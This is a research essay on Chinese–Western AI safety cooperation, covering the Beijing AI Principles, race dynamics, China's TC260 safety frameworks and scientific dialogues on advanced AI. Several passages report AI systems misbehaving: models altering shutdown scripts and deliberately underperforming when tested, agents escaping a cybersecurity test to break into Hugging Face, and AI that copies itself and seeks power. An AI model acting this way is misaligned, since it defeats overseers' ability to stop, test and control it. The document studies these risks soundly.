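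The worst example is Xinjiang, where China was holding at least a million Muslims in detention camps at the time of the study. The police there used AI alongside conventional methods against Uighurs and other minorities. Several video-surveillance projects across China required equipment that could detect Uighurs. MERICS links Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk to software for tracking minorities, and reports that iFlytek provided speech recognition to help the police monitor communications in minority languages.

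Ordinary work on fairness can't fix this. If a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with one ethnic group, engineers can try to correct them. But if the police use the system to single out that group, greater accuracy makes it more harmful.

Some of these companies were close to the Cambridge scholars' partners. Megvii was a founding member of BAAI, and one of its executives sat with Zeng on the committee behind the national principles. Alibaba belonged to the alliance that endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, which call for less discrimination, but it developed software that could detect Uighurs in images and videos.

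Critics can object that joint work on ethics lends respectability to institutions tied to the state. A Chinese institute with a Cambridge partner looks more independent, and officials can cite the partnership as a sign of good faith. MERICS notes that academic exchanges fit the government's call for more "discourse power", or influence over the terms of international debate. It cites the Berggruen Institute's centre at Peking University as an example of combining scholarship with soft power. Megvii is a cruder example of borrowed credibility. It listed a foreign expert as a member of its AI ethics committee, but he said he had never joined.

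The 2020 paper gives this objection some support, because it mentions the tracking of Uighurs only in passing. Still, Zeng and Zhe Liu both worked at Chinese state institutions and co-authored a paper that mentioned it.

The case for working together anyway depends on separating scholars from their governments. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that two academics can collaborate productively even if each has strong criticisms of the other's government. MERICS partly agreed. It thought it wrong to see all Chinese research and collaboration as serving the state, and it believed that scholars genuinely wanted to make AI beneficial. It also thought the EU's engagement with Chinese institutions and companies was critical, as long as Europeans treated official statements on ethics with great caution.

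The Pugwash conferences, which brought American and Soviet scientists together throughout the Cold War, are a precedent. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentioned them in an interview with Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, because the scientists kept sharing their views even when their governments seemed very far from trusting each other. American physicists could want Soviet physicists to understand the dangers of nuclear war without approving of the Soviet government.

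The comparison suits some subjects better than others. A discussion of how to keep an advanced system under human control gives the police little they can use, but joint research on facial recognition might help them, whatever the researchers intended. MERICS therefore wanted robust ethical standards for research with Chinese partners, and export controls to stop European research from enabling unethical uses. ChinUK's known activities were mostly workshops and translations, so it probably risked Cambridge's reputation more than it helped the Chinese police.

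A researcher in Cambridge can attack British policy with little risk, but a colleague at a state academy in Beijing probably can't criticise Chinese policy as openly. Western partners who value the relationship may become more guarded too. This is a reason for them to keep publishing their own criticisms, but it doesn't show that they should stop talking to their Chinese colleagues.

### Racing without misunderstanding

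Strategic rivalry is a different kind of barrier, because it can persist even when both sides fully understand each other. Suppose two countries each choose between developing powerful AI carefully and racing. Careful work is slower, so a country that is careful while the other races falls behind. Each country scores the possible outcomes, with higher scores being better. The numbers are invented.

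| What happens | Score if winning seems worth the danger | Score if a rushed system might escape control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries are careful | 3 | 3 |
| This country races and the other is careful | 4 | 2 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 1 |
| This country is careful and the other races | 0 | 0 |

If winning seems worth the danger, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing scores 4 instead of 3 if the other is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both were careful. Even if they understood each other's plans perfectly, they would still race. To prevent that, something would have to change the scores, such as a treaty with inspections and penalties.

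The outcome is less certain if both countries fear losing control of a rushed system. Racing alone now scores only 2, so each country does best to do what the other does. Its choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, being careful scores 3*p* on average, and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Being careful is better when *p* is above one half.

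A government that put the probability at 70% would be careful, because being careful would score 2.1 and racing would score 1.7. If a bad translation, or an inflated figure for the other country's spending, lowered its estimate to 40%, that misunderstanding alone would make it race, because being careful would then score 1.2 and racing would score 1.4.

The 2020 paper's argument is therefore much stronger if governments take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. If they don't, knowing each other better won't stop them from racing. People worried about superintelligence may do more good by convincing both governments of the danger than by explaining each country's culture to the other.

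Friendly statements aren't enough, even when both sides fear losing control. A country that secretly plans to race scores 2 instead of 1 if its rival is careful, so it has a reason to sound careful too. Outsiders also find such statements hard to check. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that policy deliberations in Beijing are opaque, so scholars have to infer the government's intentions from public messages and successive revisions of its rules. More translators would help scholars read those texts but wouldn't tell them what officials say in private.

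### Talk of a race

Talk of a race can be dangerous in itself because each country acts on what it expects of the other. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) reports that Stephen Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 of risks from the story of an AI race as well as from a real one. It adds that people who believe they are in a race may drop ethical considerations as impediments, and that even a race that is only a story makes safety precautions and dialogue less likely. In the example above, the story lowers each country's estimate of the chance that the other will be careful. If the estimate falls far enough, both countries race and the story comes true. When CSER announced the 2020 paper, it similarly warned that race narratives threatened to "seriously undermine" international cooperation.

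ÓhÉigeartaigh later questioned whether the two countries were racing at all. "If there is a race," he told Gabbott, "it's between U.S. tech companies." He worried that people were using the need to stay ahead of China to justify moving too fast. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer statement of this view, very probably from his later work "Most dangerous fiction". The passage calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. It argues that almost everyone who promotes its stronger versions is in the West, and that many of them would profit from the investment and permissive regulation the story encourages.

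People with such interests are easy to find. Eric Schmidt, who exaggerated what the 2017 plan said, headed the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and his venture capital firm invested in companies that won federal contracts, according to Gabbott. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that some privacy rules for face recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites OpenAI's more recent argument that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt American prospects in the race to AGI. Such interests give them a reason to exaggerate, but don't show that they were wrong about China.

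A bigger problem for ÓhÉigeartaigh's view is that American politicians also want to win. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both wanted to beat China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior advisers, who calculated "every move, every risk" to keep China from getting there first. Companies may benefit most from talk of a race, but the US government has based policy on it.

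There is less evidence of a race on the Chinese side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also doubted that a race to AGI had begun. Both judgements depend on what outsiders can see. The 2026 paper also warns that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

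If ÓhÉigeartaigh is right about the companies, the 2020 paper's argument applies to less of the problem than he and his colleagues thought. American AI companies share a language, a legal system and many investors. They understand one another well and compete anyway, so cultural exchange with China wouldn't stop them, and at most might make it harder for them to use China as an excuse.

### Restrictions on trade and travel

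According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the United States began restricting exports of advanced semiconductors to China in 2020, under President Trump, and the Biden administration expanded the controls four times. The second Trump administration signalled that it would simplify the controls but not abolish them. The United States also banned some investments in AI and other sensitive technologies in countries it considers a concern.

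These measures restrict technology more than conversation, so they hinder engineers who need advanced chips for a joint experiment more than philosophers who want to discuss superintelligence. While trying to slow China down, the Biden administration still left room for some useful cooperation by creating exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese organisations on technical standards.

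Chinese officials have described the dispute as a misunderstanding. In June 2023 the diplomat Wang Yi told Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, that Washington's "wrong perception" of China was the root of the tension, and demanded that the United States stop "suppressing" Chinese technology. This explanation suited Wang, because it meant that only the Americans had to change their minds. But American officials could understand China's plans correctly and still not want to sell China the best chips.

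Travel has become harder too. Gabbott reports that the Trump administration seriously debated a full ban on student visas for Chinese nationals in 2018. In a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, more than 42% of those of Chinese descent in the United States felt the government had racially profiled them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. According to MERICS, the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan warned that tension between the two countries was having a chilling effect on exchanges about AI in industry and policy.

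American and Chinese researchers nevertheless collaborated on far more AI publications than researchers from any other two countries, according to Gabbott's account of Stanford University's AI Index for 2022, though the number had fallen as political tension grew. Many joint papers are to be expected, since both countries do a great deal of AI research. Even so, years of close collaboration didn't prevent the mistrust between their governments. The decline in joint papers is also easier to explain by politics than by a sudden loss of mutual understanding.

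### Where better understanding could help

Better understanding is most useful where both countries want roughly the same thing. Siddiqui and colleagues suggested talks on technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, limited to the safety of commercial products. American and Chinese companies increasingly sell AI abroad, so both would gain from tests that foreign customers trust. Both countries also want AI-generated content to be traceable. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes leading American companies, could work with Chinese firms on this without discussing either country's political system.

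Mistaken ideas about ordinary people should also be fairly easy to correct. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cited survey research in which Americans and Chinese both had false beliefs about the other nation's character. Correcting these beliefs might make life easier for Chinese scientists abroad and make voters less receptive to talk of an AI race.

Dangerous accidents may be the best subject for cooperation on existential risk. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety and security during the Cold War to prevent unintended detonations. They didn't need to like each other's values, because each could see that an accident on the other side might be disastrous for both. If China and the United States came to see loss of control over AI in the same way, experts could help by explaining the danger and comparing ways to prevent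 it.

Explanation would help much less with chip controls, or with a race that both governments still thought worth winning. It wouldn't stop the surveillance of Uighurs either, because the officials responsible are conducting it knowingly.

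## What became of the concern with superintelligence in China?

Twenty-three days after the release of the Beijing AI Principles, a national committee published its own principles. Their last sentence closely resembles the Beijing clause on superintelligence but doesn't use that word. Since then, Chinese officials have mostly written about AI escaping human control, while a few scientists, above all Yi Zeng, have warned about superintelligence by name.

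### The national principles of June 2019

Zeng sat on the committee, which the government created in February 2019 to deal with legal and ethical questions about AI, according to CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019).

The National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also calls for continuous research on potential risks. It refers to the risks of a "higher level of AI", while the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence text names AGI and superintelligence. New America translated the committee's phrase as "increasingly advanced AI". Both Chinese texts then give the same aim, that AI should always benefit society.

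"Higher level of AI" could mean superintelligence, but it could also mean a better version of existing software, such as face recognition. The committee also left out "strategic designs" and put the sentence at the end of a principle on agile governance, which is mainly about adjusting rules as the technology changes. But the committee's English text requires the research, while the Beijing text only encourages it. This made little practical difference because neither text was binding.

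We don't know why the committee left out superintelligence. The committee was closer to the government than BAAI was, and some members may not have wanted to imply that the state thought superintelligence was possible.

The similar wording is good evidence that Zeng influenced the national text. He and his colleagues had written about long-term planning and potential risks in December 2018, two months before the committee existed, so he probably didn't get the language from it. But he could have taken his ideas straight to the committee, so the wording is weaker evidence that the clause itself influenced the text.

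When the principles came out, Zeng told China Daily that many AI scientists and engineers had no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of their work. He wanted more education for developers and the public.

The same committee issued ethical norms in September 2021 that went further on control. Under these norms, people should be able to stop an AI system at any time, and AI should always remain under human control. The norms cover AI of every kind and don't explain how people might lose control of it.

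### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

That explanation came in September 2024 from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 published the first version of its AI safety framework that year. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, dates the second version to 15 September 2025. The third followed on 14 September 2026, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the Xinhua news agency's website, lists research institutes and companies among that version's drafters.

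| Version | The danger | The response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people | Nothing specific to this danger among the measures against ethical risks |
| 2.0 (2025) | The same, perhaps after a sudden leap in intelligence | Human control at critical stages; circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations |
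| 3.0 (2026) | AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control; some models have already resisted shutdown or broken out of tests | Compulsory human approval of key decisions; an identity and limited permissions for each AI agent |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) gives little prominence to uncontrollable AI, listing it last of three ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. Against these risks it proposes filters to prevent discrimination and emergency controls for systems in important sectors. Emergency controls might help if a power company's AI malfunctioned, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere. A separate proposal to register systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity is more relevant to advanced AI.

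The drafters took loss of control more seriously in the second version of the framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that it comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. They quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who thought the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. The Straits Times reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained a new principle on preventing loss of control as a safeguard for human survival. Such commentaries are not policy, however, and Sheehan and Singer caution that the framework covers nearly thirty risks without a clear order of priority. Until then, political control of content had driven most of China's binding AI rules.

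The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is more concrete. It has a box on models that altered scripts meant to shut them down, or deliberately did worse because they recognised they were being tested. In 2024, one of the framework's general principles called for prompt action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026 it also covered threats to human survival and development. The framework also calls for research into agreed norms for catastrophic risks, which is the closest it comes to the Beijing clause.

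TC260 still gave priority to developing AI in 2026, as it had in 2024, and Sheehan and Singer judged that China weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

All three versions are guidance, but they matter because Chinese regulators tend to turn such guidance into standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 had drafted a plan for the necessary standards within four months of the first version. They also think the framework was mainly for a domestic audience, since officials released it during a Chinese cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the following week. This makes it less likely that the passages on loss of control were written just to impress foreigners.

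### From guidance to rules

China is now developing stricter rules for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and two other government bodies issued guidelines that identify "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over its decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a version of the same Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

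An agent that deletes a company's files without permission is a much smaller loss of control than a superintelligence that seeks power. But the two problems overlap, since a developer who can't stop today's agents has little chance of stopping a more capable one. Both problems became easier to discuss in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

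That month President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control, and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Because Xi used the phrase, it carries more weight with Chinese officials than anything in a technical appendix. But he did not call for a limit on how capable AI becomes. Reuters reporters concluded that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable.

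### The safety institutions

Zeng has built or led several organisations concerned with advanced AI. They overlap a good deal, so listing them makes the field look larger than it is.

Zeng's Center for Long-term AI was active by 2023. Its publications include a rethinking of "red lines" against existential risks from AI, and *Principles on symbiosis for natural life and living artificial intelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun.

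Zeng's slides for the centre accept a red line against giving up meaningful human control, but they also ask whether people need red lines of their own. In Zeng's view, an AI that can evolve might change its goals, exploit human weaknesses or deceive people without their noticing. He therefore thinks it isn't enough to align AI with human values from outside. He wants to build what he calls moral AI in stages:

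1. The system learns to perceive itself and distinguish itself from others.
2. It comes to understand what others think, and then to share what they feel.
3. This empathy leads to altruism and moral intuition.
4. The system can finally reason about right and wrong and act on its conclusions.

The experiments so far concern the early stages and are far from showing that a superintelligence would be kind. Zeng's group has published models of a robot that recognises itself in a mirror, and of the illusion that a rubber hand is one's own. The slides describe the group's work on altruism as "very initial".

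Zeng's plan also conflicts with how officials describe the danger. TC260's first framework lists self-awareness among the things that could lead AI to take control from people, while Zeng treats a sense of self as the beginning of morality. If he is wrong about the later stages, his method could produce a system with a sense of self and no concern for anyone else.

Besides serving as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Zeng directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" is OpenAI's term for ensuring that AI much smarter than people does what people intend. The city's science authorities award the title "Beijing Key Laboratory", so the city has officially recognised work on the subject of the 2019 clause, though we can't tell from the title how much money came with it.

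The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has a wider leadership, including Zeng, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) describes it as China's own AI safety institute and dates its founding to February 2025. MIRI's July edition had given June 2025, probably because the Carnegie Endowment article it cited was published then. That article's title credits "China's Top AI Thinkers" with building the institute, which suggests that scholars took the initiative. The association's name gives development equal place with safety.

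Other scholars now use the word "superintelligence". Qingfeng Yang of Fudan University and his colleagues used it in the title of a July 2026 report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, on changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence. Their advisers came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and from universities including Peking and Renmin.

### Zeng's public warnings

Zeng told TIME (2023) that he began to worry more about AI's risks around 2016. His public language became much stronger after 2019. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and then a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

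In July 2023 Zeng briefed the UN Security Council. According to MIRI, he said that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that nobody had given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". At the same meeting the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, expressed concern about control but did not speak of extinction or superintelligence. He compared badly regulated AI to a runaway horse and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

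Zeng often explains the danger by comparing humans to ants. In a lecture at Yenching Academy in November 2025, he asked whether people who fear superintelligence had ever thought of protecting ants, which are powerless against them. The comparison shows why great intelligence doesn't necessarily make a being kind to weaker ones. It also raises a problem for his moral AI, because people already have empathy and a sense of self but still pay little attention to ants.

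Some of his evidence is weaker than the rest. Answering a question at the same lecture, he described what he called a true case of a military AI that tried to attack the officer who was stopping it. The case closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and later corrected, saying it was a thought experiment.

His survey of the Chinese public is also weak evidence of concern about superintelligence. TIME reported that 91% of respondents supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks for AI models, but gave neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, so we can't tell whether the respondents were typical or whether the question encouraged them to agree. Even a perfect survey on this question would only show support for regulation in general, because people can want safety rules for chatbots without having any view on superintelligence.

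Zeng made his fullest case for going slowly in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. An open letter calling for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence prompted the interview. *China Daily* published excerpts in February 2026 as *Superintelligence development*, with a note that the views weren't necessarily its own.

In the interview Zeng treated AGI as a tool, but he thought people should regard superintelligence as more like a living being. A small difference between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe because its abilities would magnify the error. He doubted that the usual method of training AI on human feedback would work on a superintelligence. He argued that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would take cooperation. He therefore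 thought the countries with the most advanced AI had the greatest duty to prevent reckless development. He preferred to "slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible.

The official press could therefore carry arguments for slowing down. But seven months later the same newspaper criticised Americans who wanted to moderate the pace of AI. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a *China Daily* editorial called remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. *Global Times* called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

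The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Zeng wanted an international institution, and the editorial writers objected to American companies setting the pace without China. But the reaction shows how quickly an argument about safety can become an argument about who is in charge. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman answered the American warnings more calmly. He wanted stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). He too insisted that no country or company could solve the problem alone.

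Later that September, Zeng commented on the Hugging Face attack in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a broadcast that the local Chinese station 青州广电 reposted. The programme identified him as a professor at Renmin University, although *China Daily* had placed him at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in February. He thought the agents had meant no harm and had learned unacceptable methods from human behaviour recorded online. He argued that self-regulation by companies was not enough and that neutral bodies standing between companies and the government should monitor AI. This goes beyond current Chinese policy, which allows developers to commission outside assessments but doesn't station independent monitors inside companies.

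### State support for AGI

While Zeng was urging caution, Chinese governments were paying for work on AGI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the most detailed case that the Party wants to build AGI.

His best evidence comes from local initiatives in Beijing and Shanghai. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with backing from the city, the Ministry of Science and Technology and another national ministry. In 2023 Beijing announced measures to share computing power, create open datasets and explore "new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Shanghai set out its own AGI programme, with research on embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

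Other examples are weaker. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions, the first of which drew over 120 enterprises, but these were about applications. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, so some of this money probably went to ordinary large models rather than to a machine as capable as a person.

Johnson's argument about the central government requires more interpretation. He acknowledges that Xi didn't use the term AGI in his important 2018 speech on AI. The industry ministry discussed "general large models" at its 2025 meeting, and Johnson himself describes the technologies in the State Council's AI+ plan as "AGI-adjacent". He could have cited clearer evidence from April 2023, when the Politburo called for attention to developing AGI and preventing its risks.

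The Jamestown Foundation, which published the article, is a Washington think tank that studies China and other strategic rivals of the United States. Johnson calls AGI a contest between political systems, and readers who see it that way will tend to find AGI in any ambitious Chinese plan. MIRI has the opposite bias. It wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, which would be hard to enforce without China, so it has reason to collect encouraging remarks. Its piece has "promising signals" in the title and leaves out the AGI programmes.

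None of the official passages in MIRI's list mentions superintelligence or extinction. The stronger language comes from the scholars Zeng, Yao and Xiao Qian. Yao warned of "existential risks", and Xiao, of Tsinghua University, wanted China and the United States to build enough trust to deal with them.

A list of favourable quotations also misses part of Xiao's position. *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (曹, 2026), an article in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, reports her view that in the age of AI, failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. She added that development couldn't last without safety, because a major accident would destroy public trust. Many Chinese officials could probably agree with both statements, but neither MIRI nor Johnson gives that position in full.

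Support for AGI is consistent with the Beijing clause, because the drafters never asked anyone to stop developing AGI. Peking and Tsinghua universities endorsed the clause in 2019 and became partners in the Beijing AGI institute the following year. Zeng's own field, brain-inspired AI, is one of the routes to AGI that the city supports. We can't judge from public statements whether safety research is keeping up with this effort, which is the harder test. Companies have become more ambitious. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, which belongs to the alliance that endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

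### How much the clause influenced policy

The clause, or at least its lead drafter, very probably influenced the national principles of June 2019, but there is much less reason to think it influenced the policies that followed.

TC260's first framework came more than five years after the clause. In that time, ChatGPT made advanced AI a practical concern for every large government, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety with the United States and others. TC260 presented its framework as a way to implement the government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, not the 2019 principles.

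The framework's content also suggests other sources. The Beijing AI Principles mention superintelligence but don't describe how it might become dangerous. TC260's framework describes AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power, which is much closer to the arguments of Nick Bostrom and other Western researchers. Those ideas could have reached Chinese experts through books, technical papers, international meetings or Zeng himself. The 2026 version relies heavily on incidents at AI companies, which would have alarmed regulators even without the 2019 clause on superintelligence.

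Zeng worked on both 2019 texts and later discussed TC260's third framework on air, which provides some continuity. The case for influence from 2019 would be much stronger if records showed that he or his institutes had written the passages on loss of control. Without such records, it seems most likely that the clause came early but TC260 would have written much the same framework anyway.

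## Did these contacts lead to later scientific and government dialogue?

From late 2023, Chinese and Western scientists met more often to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and their governments began to do the same. Some of the participants, most notably Yi Zeng, had taken part in the earlier contacts. That overlap alone does little to show that the earlier contacts led to the later dialogue, because few scholars work on this subject and they would probably keep meeting regardless of who invited them.

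Four questions help to tell influence from coincidence:

- Who convened the event and paid for it?
- Which participants came from the contacts of 2018–2022?
- Did their statements repeat ideas from the Beijing AI Principles or the 2020 paper that weren't already common elsewhere?
- Would the event probably have happened anyway?

The last question matters most and is the hardest to answer. The best evidence would be organisers' accounts of why they invited particular people, but few organisers seem to have published one.

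### The Bletchley summit

The British government convened and paid for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. Its decision to invite China was controversial, and Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued that Britain couldn't keep its public safe from AI if it excluded a leading AI power. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology.

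Sunak and Cleverly's position was consistent with the 2020 paper. But they argued from China's strength in AI, which any adviser could have pointed out, and did not rely on the paper's more distinctive claim about cultural misunderstanding.

Several organisations from the early contacts took part, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works, and the Future of Life Institute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Jess Whittlestone had become head of AI policy, also took part. The centre advises British policymakers on extreme risks, so she and her colleagues could have argued for inviting China, but it isn't clear whether they did, or whether ministers needed persuading.

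China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. In a passage that MIRI quotes, they agreed that many of AI's risks are "inherently international in nature" and that countries can best address them by working together. They also recognised that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks. Each country remained free to choose its own policies.

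The Beijing clause had also encouraged research on risks, and the 2020 paper had also argued that countries could cooperate without adopting identical rules. But diplomats use such language in most declarations, so it is poor evidence of borrowing. The signatories didn't mention superintelligence. On the second day, a smaller group of countries and companies reached an agreement on government testing of new models, but China didn't join it.

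The summit would almost certainly have taken place without the Cambridge–Beijing contacts. Sunak announced it in June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and shortly after the heads of several AI companies had publicly compared the risk from AI to that of nuclear war. He would have had to decide whether to invite China in any case. The early contacts may have made it easier to find suitable Chinese guests, but that is a much smaller contribution than causing the invitation.

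### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The same autumn, a group of scientists met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and published a joint statement just before the summit. The convenors were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, a small organisation that supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs.

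| Meeting | What the scientists called for | Chinese participants included | Western participants included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance; at least a third of AI research budgets for safety | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Hongjiang Zhang | Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks | Yao, Zeng, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tiejun Huang | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Toby Ord |
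| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements and institutions for AI emergencies; stronger safety guarantees from developers; research on checking safety claims | Yao, Zeng, Xue, Fu, Jie Tang | Bengio, Russell, Mary Robinson |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations; global red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards; systems designed to be safe from the start | Yao, Xue, Fu, Bowen Zhou | Hinton, Russell, Gillian Hadfield |

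These are non-binding requests to governments and developers. Some signatories worked for AI companies. Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and Zhipu's chief scientist and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice. The day after agreeing the Beijing text, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who, according to the organisers, responded enthusiastically.

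Several people from the early contacts signed the later statements. Zeng signed the first three. Huang, who had debated superintelligence in Puerto Rico in 2019, signed in Beijing, as did Ord, a philosopher who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Berggruen Institute's China Center had sent people to the Cambridge workshop. The institute later helped to host the Venice meeting, and its president signed the statement.

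Cambridge, though, is almost absent from the first three statements. Of the five scholars who wrote the 2020 paper, only Zeng signed any of them. This is surprising, because the dialogues closely resemble the international community of experts that the paper recommended. Russell did lead a CFI partner group at Berkeley, which connects him to Cambridge but not obviously to its work with China.

The convenors didn't need Cambridge to introduce them. Yao had spent decades at American universities before moving to Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang had been an executive at Microsoft. Yao, Bengio and Hinton have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so other scientists would probably have accepted their invitations even without ChinUK.

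The scientists in Beijing recalled that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues had used the same precedent, but it is an obvious one for anybody who wants rivals to cooperate on a dangerous technology. The scientists' red lines were new because they were meant to forbid certain kinds of system altogether, whereas the Beijing AI Principles encouraged research and set no limits.

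The red lines may also have influenced China's later policy. Six months after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its first safety framework, which warned about AI that copies itself and seeks power. The scientists had used both examples and spoken to senior officials, and two of them, Zeng and Xue, already advised the government. The dialogues are therefore a more likely source for the warning than the 2019 clause, but the connection is only plausible, because the same ideas were available in Western research.

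### The people who continued the work

Brian Tse is the clearest example of someone turning the early contacts into a lasting institution. In Puerto Rico he had called for an international network of experts and for work to connect Chinese and Western principles. He then founded Concordia AI in Beijing, which does much of what he proposed. It took part in the Bletchley summit and runs the website *Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety*, which publishes Chinese scientists' views in English. One of MIRI's quotations from Zeng comes from this site.

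Concordia's work reaches Western campaigners who don't read Chinese, which helps with the language barrier identified in the 2020 paper. But Concordia grew out of Oxford, where Tse was an affiliate, and the Future of Life Institute's conference. The Cambridge partnership apparently had no part in founding it.

Zeng was a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. The secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed its 39 members in October 2023. They included Amandeep Singh Gill, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER. Gill and Ruttkamp-Bloem had been on the panel that Zeng moderated in December 2021, at the workshop he ran with ÓhÉigeartaigh.

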